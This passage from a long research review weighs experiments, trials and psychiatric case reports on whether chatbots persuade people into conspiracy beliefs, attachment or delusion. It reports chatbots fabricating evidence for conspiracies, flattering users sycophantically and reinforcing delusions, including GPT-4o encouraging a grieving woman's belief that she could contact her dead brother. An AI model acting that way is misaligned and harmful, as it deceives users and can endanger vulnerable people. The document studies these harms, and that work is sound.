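| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Standard GPT-4o did about as well as the version without safeguards, because its safeguards hardly ever stopped it from arguing for a conspiracy. But GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to, and usually argued against it instead. Belief among those participants fell by 14 points.

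Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments also helped. The rise in belief shrank by about two-thirds, while the model's success at arguing against conspiracies hardly changed. In about 15% of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory at all, and belief fell. In the rest, it still raised belief 64% as much as the standard model did, partly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much as the truthful but sycophantic bot did in Chandra and colleagues' simulations.

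One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant was 99% sure, which meets Chandra and colleagues' definition of a catastrophic spiral. The researchers then disclosed that the AI might have lied, and a second chatbot rebutted the false claims one by one. The participant's confidence dropped to 10%.

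This was typical in direction but not in size. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points on average, leaving it almost six points below its starting level. Delusions resist contrary evidence, so these people had not acquired delusions. However, they had held the belief for only a few minutes, and they learned that their source had deceived them, which users in a delusional spiral normally don't find out.

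The correction also means that nobody knows how long the raised beliefs would have lasted. The evidence on duration comes from conversations that argued against conspiracies. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), one such conversation cut belief by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations about the shootings of Donald Trump and Charlie Kirk within days of the events. A conversation lowered belief in conspiracy theories about the shootings by about seven points compared with an unrelated chat. Two months later, people who had discussed the Trump shooting with the debunking chatbot were less suspicious about a second attempt on his life. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect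 on beliefs about a later mass shooting in Michigan.

### How unevenly people moved

An average rise of 13.6 points could hide a small group of very suggestible people and a large group who didn't move at all. Costello and colleagues report that 7% of participants moved 40 points or more towards the conspiracy, which makes it possible to check. Nobody could rise by more than 75 points, because everyone started above 25. The 7% can therefore have contributed at most

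0.07 × 75 = 5.25 points

to the average. The other 8.35 points must have come from people who each moved by less than 40, and it takes at least 8.35/40 = 21% of participants to supply them. So even on the most lopsided assumptions, 28% of participants moved towards the conspiracy. If the changes followed a bell curve, it was nearly 80%.

Some participants may only have wanted to be agreeable. People who had talked to a chatbot that promoted the theory were not much more willing to post in support of it on social media, which suggests their new belief was fairly tentative. But this evidence suggests that chatbots can shift the opinions of more than a small minority of people.

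It is tempting to treat the 7% as the vulnerable group. The confidence interval around the average implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 17 points, and a bell curve with that spread puts

1 − Φ((40 − 13.6)/17) = 6%

of people above 40. The observed 7% is close to this, so the large movers look like the tail of a single distribution.

The spread also doesn't show that some people are always easier to move. Someone might move 45 points because they are gullible, because they picked a theory with a lot of suggestive facts behind it, or because the chatbot happened to use the one argument that worked. Some of the change could also be measurement error, since people don't place a slider in exactly the same spot twice. Costello and colleagues tested each person only once. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to bring the same people back for a conversation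 about another theory. If susceptibility were a perfectly stable trait, the same 7% would move 40 points again, whereas if the differences were all luck, only 7% of them would.

The starting rating also affects who counts as a large mover. A person who began at 55 had to reach 95 to count as a large mover towards the conspiracy, but only had to drop to 15 to count as one away from it. This may partly explain why 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, more than twice the share who did when it argued for it.

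### Who moved most

Costello and colleagues also looked for traits that predicted how much people's beliefs moved. They pooled the four experiments and estimated each person's "swing", the difference between how strongly they would believe the theory after a chatbot argued for it and after one argued against it. The average swing was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable quarter. Since even the least movable quarter moved on average, this is evidence against the idea that most people are immune.

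The range between the quarters probably exaggerates how much people differ, because the analysis also included the topic and the model. Adding the two columns of the table above gives a swing of about 16 points for GPT-4o limited to accurate claims and about 40 for Claude, a difference about as large as the gap between the quarters. The topic made a similar difference, with a swing of 38.7 points for the theory that 9/11 was an inside job and 18.3 for the theory of a cover-up at Area 51.

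Among personal characteristics, attitudes to AI best predicted the size of the swing. Each standard deviation of extra trust in AI added 5.4 points to it, while more education reduced it by 1.6 points. Women moved somewhat more than men, mainly when the chatbot argued against the theory. Age, race, religiosity and politics were not reliably associated with the swing. General conspiracy-mindedness was not among the strongest predictors.

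Trust in AI can change, however. In the first experiment, one conversation with the chatbot that promoted a conspiracy raised people's trust in AI by a third of a standard deviation. If people are easier to persuade when they trust AI, and trust it more when it tells them what they half suspected, then they could become more susceptible with use.

Yet people who were already frequent AI users were harder to persuade, by 4.2 points of swing. They may have learned from experience that chatbots make mistakes, or sceptical people may find more uses for AI. Either way, the simplest version of the exposure hypothesis, that every hour with a chatbot makes a person easier to persuade, does not predict this result.

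There is less evidence on how the strength of prior belief affects susceptibility, because Costello and colleagues excluded anyone who was fairly sure either way. In the experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings, firm believers were no harder to talk out of a conspiracy than tentative ones, and for Kirk they moved slightly more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied persuasion on British policy questions. Among people who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, some of whom were champion debaters. A firm opinion on policy is therefore not much protection against a capable model, but this may not hold for convictions about the nature of reality.

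These participants were mostly volunteers from online research panels. In the first two conspiracy experiments, their average age was 59, and they had to pass a series of attention checks. People who are in crisis or haven't slept for three days are unlikely to be among them, so the experiments may miss the most vulnerable people. But they provide evidence about everyone else, the group the two hypotheses disagree about.

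### Facts, warmth and length

AI companions are designed to be warm, but warmth seems to do little to persuade people in a single conversation. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 people, using a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories and removing its possible advantages one at a time. The chatbot worked about as well when the researchers halved the length of its replies, presented the exchange as a debate, or replaced the whole conversation with one tailored message. It also worked when they told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Only forbidding it to use facts and arguments substantially weakened the effect.

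*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* tests warmth more directly. The researchers gave people advice about a personal conflict in either a friendly, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style did not significantly affect how right people felt they were. A bond that takes weeks to form might matter more than a friendly tone in one message.

The amount of information seems to matter, with diminishing returns. Hackenburg and colleagues' unrestricted AI wrote about 294 words per reply and moved people's agreement by roughly 14 points compared with a chat about a non-political topic. When the researchers limited it to about 51 words per reply and made it answer as slowly as a human typist, it still moved people by nearly 10 points, some 70% of the original effect. Conversations with the two versions had the same number of turns, so they differed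 in intensity rather than exposure. But the pattern resembles the one for repeated statements, where the first showing produced much of the effect.

### Chatbots that agree without instructions to persuade

Several experiments have tested how a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot affects people. Sycophancy is a more common worry than chatbots promoting conspiracy theories, which companies don't normally instruct them to do.

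Batista and Griffiths tested their account of confirming evidence by giving 557 people a puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. Over three rounds they stated a guess, rated their confidence in it and received new numbers from GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many other rules, such as "goes up by two", also fit the first example.

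| What the chatbot supplied | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its default replies | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Numbers that fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The default chatbot, which had not been told to flatter anyone, had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. About 94% of the default chatbot's users ended with a wrong answer, and on average they were more confident than when they began.

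The rise of 5.4 points is small, though. Most of the difference between the groups comes from people who saw unexpected numbers and rightly began to doubt themselves. The default chatbot did harm mainly by not showing people an example that would have exposed their mistake. This can only happen to people who have no other source of examples, and participants in the experiment had none. Allan Brooks was in a similar position because he couldn't check ChatGPT's mathematics himself.

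Agreement from a chatbot also changes people's opinions about politics and themselves. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. The chatbot's one-sided facts caused the shift in attitudes, while its validation only made the conversation more enjoyable. People also considered the sycophantic chatbot unbiased.

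In another experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions*, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those whose chatbot disapproved of their actions, and they were 10% less willing to make amends. The researchers still found these effects after controlling for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, and they conclude that "almost anyone can be susceptible".

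This conclusion goes further than the data. Even if no measured trait predicts whose beliefs change, those people may still be a minority who share an unmeasured trait. The experiment also had no neutral comparison, so a difference between people the chatbot praised and people it criticised could come entirely from the criticism.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a comparison with no chatbot. In the study, 1,510 people each made ten decisions, drawn from a set of 30 that included dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings and pricing two bags of coffee. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chose at once or first talked for about three minutes with a standard chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

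The standard chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Even so, it moved people away from that leaning. People who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they were without a chatbot. The more sycophantic chatbot removed this benefit but didn't push people significantly further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would entrench people's leanings. Frequent AI users benefited more than others, which fits their greater resistance in the conspiracy experiments.

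These results are compatible. Sycophancy pushes people towards their own view in all of these experiments, but a chatbot also supplies information, and a typical chatbot often supplies enough to outweigh the flattery. In the number puzzle, the chatbot withheld the useful information, so people became more confident but not more accurate. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks with a correct answer, people became more confident and slightly more accurate. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models also had no effect on political attitudes in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, and only deliberately sycophantic or disagreeable models sometimes did.

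An average improvement doesn't rule out harm to a few people, and few of those 30 decisions involve anyone's pride. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy might outweigh the improvement on subjects closer to a person's identity. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots led people to rate themselves further above average in intelligence and empathy. ChatGPT told Brooks that he was creating a new mathematical framework, which was a claim about him as well as about mathematics.

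## Trials lasting several weeks

People with AI companions talk to them for weeks or months, so experiments with one conversation leave out most of the exposure. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of dose so far in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. Some participants talked to the chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and others talked to it once.

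The four-week trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. They mostly used general assistants such as ChatGPT (68%), while 5% used products designed for companionship. Most participants had therefore not sought out an AI companion, which makes the trial useful for judging how susceptible the general population is.

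### How the trial varied intensity and exposure

The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model whose internal workings researchers can alter. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers that pushes the activations in a chosen direction. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. At one of the middle layers, they replaced the activations *A* with

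*A* + λ*v*,

where *v* is the steering vector and λ sets the intensity. At λ = 1 the chatbot joked, displayed emotion, claimed to have had experiences of its own and acted as if it cared about the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Each participant had the same setting all month: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

Steering the chatbot to be warm was harder than instructing it in words, but users can undo an instruction by asking for a different style. In simulated tests, such requests moved the instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale and the steered model by less than a quarter of a point. The settings were also fairly realistic, since the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the steered model at λ = 0.28.

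There were 20 conversations, each lasting 5 to 10 minutes. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or British policy, with a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session under the same conditions and answered more questions roughly a month later.

The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. Some of the effects attributed to relationship-seeking may therefore come from sycophancy.

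### Beliefs about AI consciousness

At the end of the month, participants rated from 0 to 100 how conscious AI assistants seem and whether they are conscious. The second rating combined five questions, including whether AI can feel emotions. People who had talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot (λ above zero) rated AI assistants 11.0 points higher on seeming conscious and 4.9 points higher on being conscious than people who had talked to a relationship-avoiding one.

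The second result matters more here because it concerns beliefs about AI in general. A person can find one chatbot very lifelike without changing their beliefs about AI as a whole. Nobody had told the chatbot to argue that AI is conscious, although a chatbot's talk about its feelings does in a sense imply that it is conscious.

The 4.9-point shift was small. Most participants still didn't think AI was conscious. By comparison, a chatbot told to promote a conspiracy theory can shift belief by more than 13 points in one conversation. Philosophers also disagree about whether AI could be conscious, so the shift isn't clearly towards a false belief.

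As in the conspiracy experiments, a small average shift could hide a large shift in a few people. It is also unclear which way people's beliefs moved, because they answered these questions only at the end and the study compared two kinds of chatbot. Part of the gap may exist because the cold, formal chatbot made people less inclined to think AI is conscious.

After a single session, the difference in whether people thought AI really is conscious was only 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Kirk and colleagues conclude that changing beliefs about AI in general takes repeated interactions. This is the trial's best evidence for the exposure hypothesis, but the timing of the questions could also explain the result. The single-session group answered a month after their only conversation, whereas the others answered on the day of their twentieth. One conversation might shift the belief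 by several points, but the effect could wear off within a month. Participants were also not randomly assigned to one study or the other, although both studies drew on the same pool of volunteers.

### Attachment and the dose-response curves

The trial's other main outcomes concerned attachment. The differences below are between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots, on scales from 0 to 100.

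| Measure | Difference in points | As intensity rises | Over the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI really is conscious | +4.9 | Rises in a straight line | Measured once |
| Chatbot is more a friend than a tool | +14.5 | Peaks at λ = 0.5 | Steady after the first week |
| Feels understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | Peaks at λ = 0.5 | Falls |
| Sad when the week's conversations end | +6.0 | Peaks at λ = 0.5 | Rises |
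| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Peaks at λ = 0.5 | Measured before and after |
| Chatbot is engaging | +7.4 | Peaks at λ = 0.5 | Advantage shrinks |

People became most attached to the chatbot at moderate intensity. At λ = 1, the highest intensity, they liked it less and became less attached to it, perhaps because effusive warmth from a machine is off-putting. However, their belief that AI is conscious kept rising with intensity.

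In the trial, everyone had about the same number of conversations whether they liked the chatbot or not. Outside the trial, people who find a chatbot cloying will probably use it less, so a very intense model may change beliefs more per conversation but over fewer conversations. A moderately warm model could do more harm overall because people would keep using it.

In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking chatbot 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session as the novelty wore off. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week across all settings, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking chatbot. Most of this rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may reflect the end of the study more than a steadily deepening bond.

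At the end, participants could stop immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Of those who had used the chatbot for a month, 44% said goodbye, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had used it only once. This could reflect attachment or ordinary politeness towards something they had talked to 20 times. People who said goodbye did report being much sadder about their conversations ending than people who didn't.

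Four weeks of using relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that the evidence does not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

### Number needed to harm

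Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from research on drugs and gambling. They measured wanting by how sad people felt when the week's conversations ended. For each person, they fitted one trend line for liking and another for wanting, then sorted people by the direction of the two lines.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
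|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The paper describes the 23.0% as showing signs of "dependency formation", which sounds like a large vulnerable group. However, wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%. If the two trends had nothing to do with each other, the share of people with both would be

0.682 × 0.411 = 28%.

The 23% of users who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less are fewer than chance alone would produce. They are probably not a distinct type of user. For many of them, the two lines may have happened to slope in different directions, perhaps only slightly.

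It is still informative to ask whether the chatbot's behaviour changed how many people had this profile. The formula for the number needed to harm is

1 / (risk in the exposed group − risk in the comparison group).

For every 23 people who used relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding AI, one additional person had the profile. This is a difference of 4.3 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, it implies that about 25% of the relationship-seeking group had the profile, compared with 21% of the relationship-avoiding group. The difference was larger, at one additional person for every 11, when relationship-seeking AI used for emotional conversations was compared with relationship-avoiding AI used to discuss policy. The implied rates are about 27% and 18%.

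The researchers assigned these conditions at random, so prior vulnerability is unlikely to explain the differences. But 18% of the people who discussed policy with a cold chatbot also had the "dependency" profile, so about two-thirds of the people in the companion-like group who had the profile would probably have had it with the cold chatbot too.

A number needed to harm of 23 could arise either because one person in 23 is vulnerable and the other 22 are safe, or because the chatbot shifted everyone slightly. In the liability-threshold model, shifting the whole population by 0.14 standard deviations raises the share above a threshold from 21% to 25%.

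The number also depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Suppose that the same 0.14 shift applied to an illness that affects one person in a thousand. The share affected would rise from 0.10% to

1 − Φ(3.09 − 0.14) = 0.16%,

and the number needed to harm would be about 1,700. Nobody knows whether companion use shifts liability to delusions by this much, or at all. The figures of 23 and 11 apply to a mild pattern of feelings about a chatbot and say very little about how many people must use one for somebody to become delusional.

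### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), another four-week trial, is often cited as evidence that heavy chatbot use is harmful. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

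In their revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of these randomly assigned conditions. They had first reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, but only after controlling for daily time spent with the chatbot. This is a problem because the conditions changed how long people used it, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. Among people who used it for five minutes a day, those assigned to text were keener than the average text user, while those assigned to the engaging voice were less keen than the average user of that voice, so comparing them undoes much of the benefit of randomising.

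In the finding that attracted attention, people who spent longer with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and seeing less of other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This is a correlation, because participants chose their own hours. For example, a man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week will probably be lonelier by the fourth, and may also talk to ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how participants would have fared otherwise.

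Randomly assigning the amount of use avoids this problem. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. Those who gave them up for 14 days became less lonely and saw more people in person, and they were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again. Most had used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, and some said they had turned to other people for help instead. Participants knew they had given up AI and may have made an effort to socialise. But the result suggests that the correlation in the MIT and OpenAI trial is at least partly causal.

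Loneliness isn't a false belief. It matters because someone who sees fewer people has fewer chances to hear that an idea is wrong.

Some studies have followed people for much longer but did not randomise them. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness predicted later use of chatbots for company, and such use predicted later loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later, but only 439 took part. Those who kept using it for companionship tended to have lower well-being. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, which helps only if they understood why people dropped out.

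### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

The mathematical models described earlier predict that a sycophantic chatbot will make its users more and more certain. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested a similar prediction over three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Participants assigned a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. Many of the suggested topics involved a questionable plan, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so agreement could do some harm.

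People with the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than people with the neutral one, and certainty stayed level or fell slightly over the weeks. They also didn't become less intellectually humble or rate themselves further above the average person. In shorter experiments, however, Rathje and colleagues had found that sycophantic chatbots inflated people's opinions of themselves.

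This is evidence against the idea that three weeks of flattery will make most people steadily surer of whatever they think. It is weaker evidence against delusional spirals, in which people return to the same belief again and again, because participants picked from 16 topics and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. Participants who switched topics gave the chatbot little chance to build up any one idea.

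Memory alone may not make much difference. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, remembering earlier conversations made a chatbot seem more conscious and a little more like a friend, but had few other effects. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with and without personal information about their 992 users, who received relationship advice over five days. Users' feelings of closeness to the chatbot and opinions of its competence depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. But these participants also discussed set topics. Nobody has yet run a trial in which people spend a month developing a theory of their own with help from a chatbot that remembers it.

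The sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial made participants less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. They rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent just as much time with others. They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask their close friends and family. Someone affected in this way might take an odd new idea to the chatbot instead of to a friend who would question it.

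### Were some people affected more than others?

The trials found few traits that reliably made people more susceptible. Ibrahim and colleagues specified several traits in advance, and in the three-week trial the effects were not detectably larger in people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more initial trust in AI. They argue that sycophancy can therefore affect "even the median user".

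But the trial was too small to rule out substantial differences between people. With roughly 340 people in each group, the standard error of an effect is about 0.08 standard deviations. The difference in effect between two halves of the sample, split by some trait, has a standard error about twice as large, at 0.15. The shift towards seeking advice from the chatbot averaged 0.19 standard deviations. Even if it were 0.34 in the more susceptible half and 0.04 in the other, the trial would have had only a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

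In exploratory analyses, Fang and colleagues found that people who tend to get attached to others, or to avoid their own emotions, ended the month lonelier than their starting scores predicted. They also found that people who had used companion chatbots before became more dependent on ChatGPT. These could be signs of vulnerability, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so they aren't evidence that chatbot use affected these people differently. People who avoid their emotions, for example, might have become lonelier that month anyway.

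People who trusted the chatbot more also became more dependent on it, but the researchers measured trust at the end of the study, so the month's conversations could have produced that trust. Ibrahim and colleagues measured trust beforehand and found that it made no detectable difference.

A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review that summarises the results, Replika had no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness or relationships. But people who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported that it affected their dealings with other people more. The word games were more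 habit-forming than Replika.

Susceptibility plausibly varies with how much people want company, which changes with their circumstances, as it did among people who joined cults. But nobody randomly assigned how human-like the chatbot seemed to each person, so those who thought it human-like may simply have been more willing to report that it had affected them.

### Minutes a day instead of hours

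The trials used far less exposure than the reported cases of delusion involved. Twenty conversations of 5 to 10 minutes come to between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes over a month. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes a day, which over 28 days is

27.65 × 28 / 60 = 12.9 hours.

Eugene Torres talked to ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day, much longer than participants in the trials did. The trials therefore can't show whether the effect levels off after the first few hours of use or rises sharply when use starts to replace sleep.

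None of these trials reports a measure of delusions, either. In their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues asked participants about their beliefs about AI, not about their own lives. They also had participants discuss moral dilemmas and charity donations each week to see how far the chatbot could influence them, but kept those results for a separate paper.

Even with a good measure of delusions, the trial would have been too small to detect the rise in delusions from the first section's example. That would take more than 3,000 people in each group, and only about 800 had a relationship-seeking chatbot.

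Participants had a "Report Harm" button in every conversation and used it only for technical problems. Even if none of the 1,996 people who started the conversations was harmed, the true rate of harm at this dose could be as high as 0.15% (the upper 95% confidence limit). But the lack of harm reports is poor evidence that nobody was harmed, because a person who believes that a chatbot has helped them make a great discovery has no reason to press the button.

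## Case reports, health records and surveys of people at risk

Most of the evidence about delusions comes from people who have already seen a psychiatrist. Clinicians can ask about family history, drugs and sleep, and they can usually tell a delusion from an odd opinion. But they can't know how a patient would have fared without the chatbot.

### A woman looking for her dead brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first cases in the psychiatric literature. Ms. A was a 26-year-old medical professional who had never had psychosis or mania. She took an antidepressant for depression and anxiety, and the stimulant methylphenidate for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She also had a firm understanding of how language models work.

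The woman began using GPT-4o after losing 36 hours of sleep while on call, partly for mundane questions and partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT told her that it could never replace her brother. But it also produced a long list of traces he had left online, and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging in real life and that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him. Her delusions cleared on antipsychotic medication, and she went home after a week.

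Ms. A's case supports the exposure hypothesis because she had no earlier psychosis and the chat logs show that ChatGPT added to her delusional ideas. Patients sometimes believe that a television is sending them messages, but the television adds nothing to that belief. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped to form Ms. A's delusions.

The case also supports the fixed-subgroup hypothesis. The patient had a mood disorder, took a stimulant, had barely slept and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Her delusion developed within days of her first using the chatbot, which is surprisingly fast if long exposure matters most. Her sleep loss fits either hypothesis, because she was awake for the first 36 hours for work and then stayed up the next night using the chatbot.

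Three months later she became ill again. Her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she was using ChatGPT heavily. By then it ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". After losing sleep on a trip, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was "phishing" her. Pierre and colleagues say these delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, which suggests its role in the first episode may have been coincidental.

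The second episode comes close to testing whether the chatbot's encouragement mattered, because the sleep loss, the stimulant and the heavy use were all present again but most of the encouragement was missing. The test is imperfect because Ms. A already had a delusion to return to and had stopped taking the drug that cleared it. If GPT-4o did give her the belief, it could have returned without encouragement from GPT-5.

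### Heavy use as a symptom

Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported the case, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem in López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. He has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. Heavy chatbot use might be a symptom in the same way. Alternatively, it might cause psychosis in someone who was never predisposed to it, or make an illness that was coming anyway start sooner or be more severe.

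Epidemiologists call it reverse causation when an illness leads to the exposure suspected of causing it. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who entered a programme for first-episode psychosis believing that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. Six weeks into treatment he had improved little, and his parents reported that he had gone from spending a few hours on games and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. A psychiatrist who first met him then might well have blamed the chatbot, although his delusions began before he used it this heavily.

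In Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), Julia Sheffield, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, explains why people in early psychosis might turn to chatbots. Early psychosis is confusing, people going through it are "hungry for answers", and a chatbot will discuss their experiences for as long as they like. Sheffield thinks these conversations can then make the psychosis worse, so chatbots could contribute to the illness even if it began before the heavy use.

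Even when attention falls on the chatbot, something else can cause the illness. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a bot over three months. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers, and she developed delusions of grandeur. But she also arrived at hospital with a fever, cold symptoms, total insomnia and fluctuating confusion, which made a physical illness a serious possibility. Drugs complicate other cases. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice during a mania that the paper attributes to substance use. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) reports another psychosis that occurred alongside a substance-induced one.

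### Young adults at higher and lower risk

In July 2025, Buck and Maheux surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 from an online research panel for *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. They analysed responses from 952 people, 846 of whom had used generative AI. They divided these users into higher-risk and lower-risk groups using a 21-item questionnaire about early symptoms of psychosis and how distressing those symptoms were.

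| | Higher risk (241 users) | Lower risk (605 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Starts six or more conversations a day | 18.0% | 9.5% |
| Typical session lasts over 30 minutes | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| Sees AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| Says AI communicates things only they can understand | 25.3% | 7.6% |
| Says AI provides facts about how others are working to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% |

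People at higher risk used AI more often but were no more likely to have ever tried it. The difference in session length could easily be due to chance, although the paper's abstract lists it with the other differences.

"Higher risk" is a loose label, since it covers 28% of the people surveyed and very few of them will ever develop a psychotic disorder. Some of the delusion-like items are also poor signs of delusion. For example, 25.7% of the higher-risk group agreed that AI interacts with them in a special way because of who they are, which is roughly true of a chatbot that remembers its user. People who agree with odd statements on one questionnaire may also simply be more likely to agree with them on another.

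But the lower-risk group is two and a half times as large as the higher-risk group, so it still includes 46 of the 107 people who said that AI communicates things only they can understand, and 60 of the 113 who used AI several times a day. If such experiences lead to harm, a warning aimed only at people with high scores would miss nearly half of those who have them.

Buck and Maheux asked about symptoms and AI use at the same moment, so they couldn't judge causation and didn't try to. How strong an association could reverse causation produce by itself? Suppose that chatbots are harmless and that 100 people in a population of 100,000 are about to develop psychosis whatever they do. Let 22% of these 100 use AI several times a day, like the higher-risk group in the survey, and let 9.9% of everyone else do so. The rate of psychosis among heavy users is then

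22 / (22 + 9,890) = 0.22%,

and among lighter users it is

78 / (78 + 90,010) = 0.087%.

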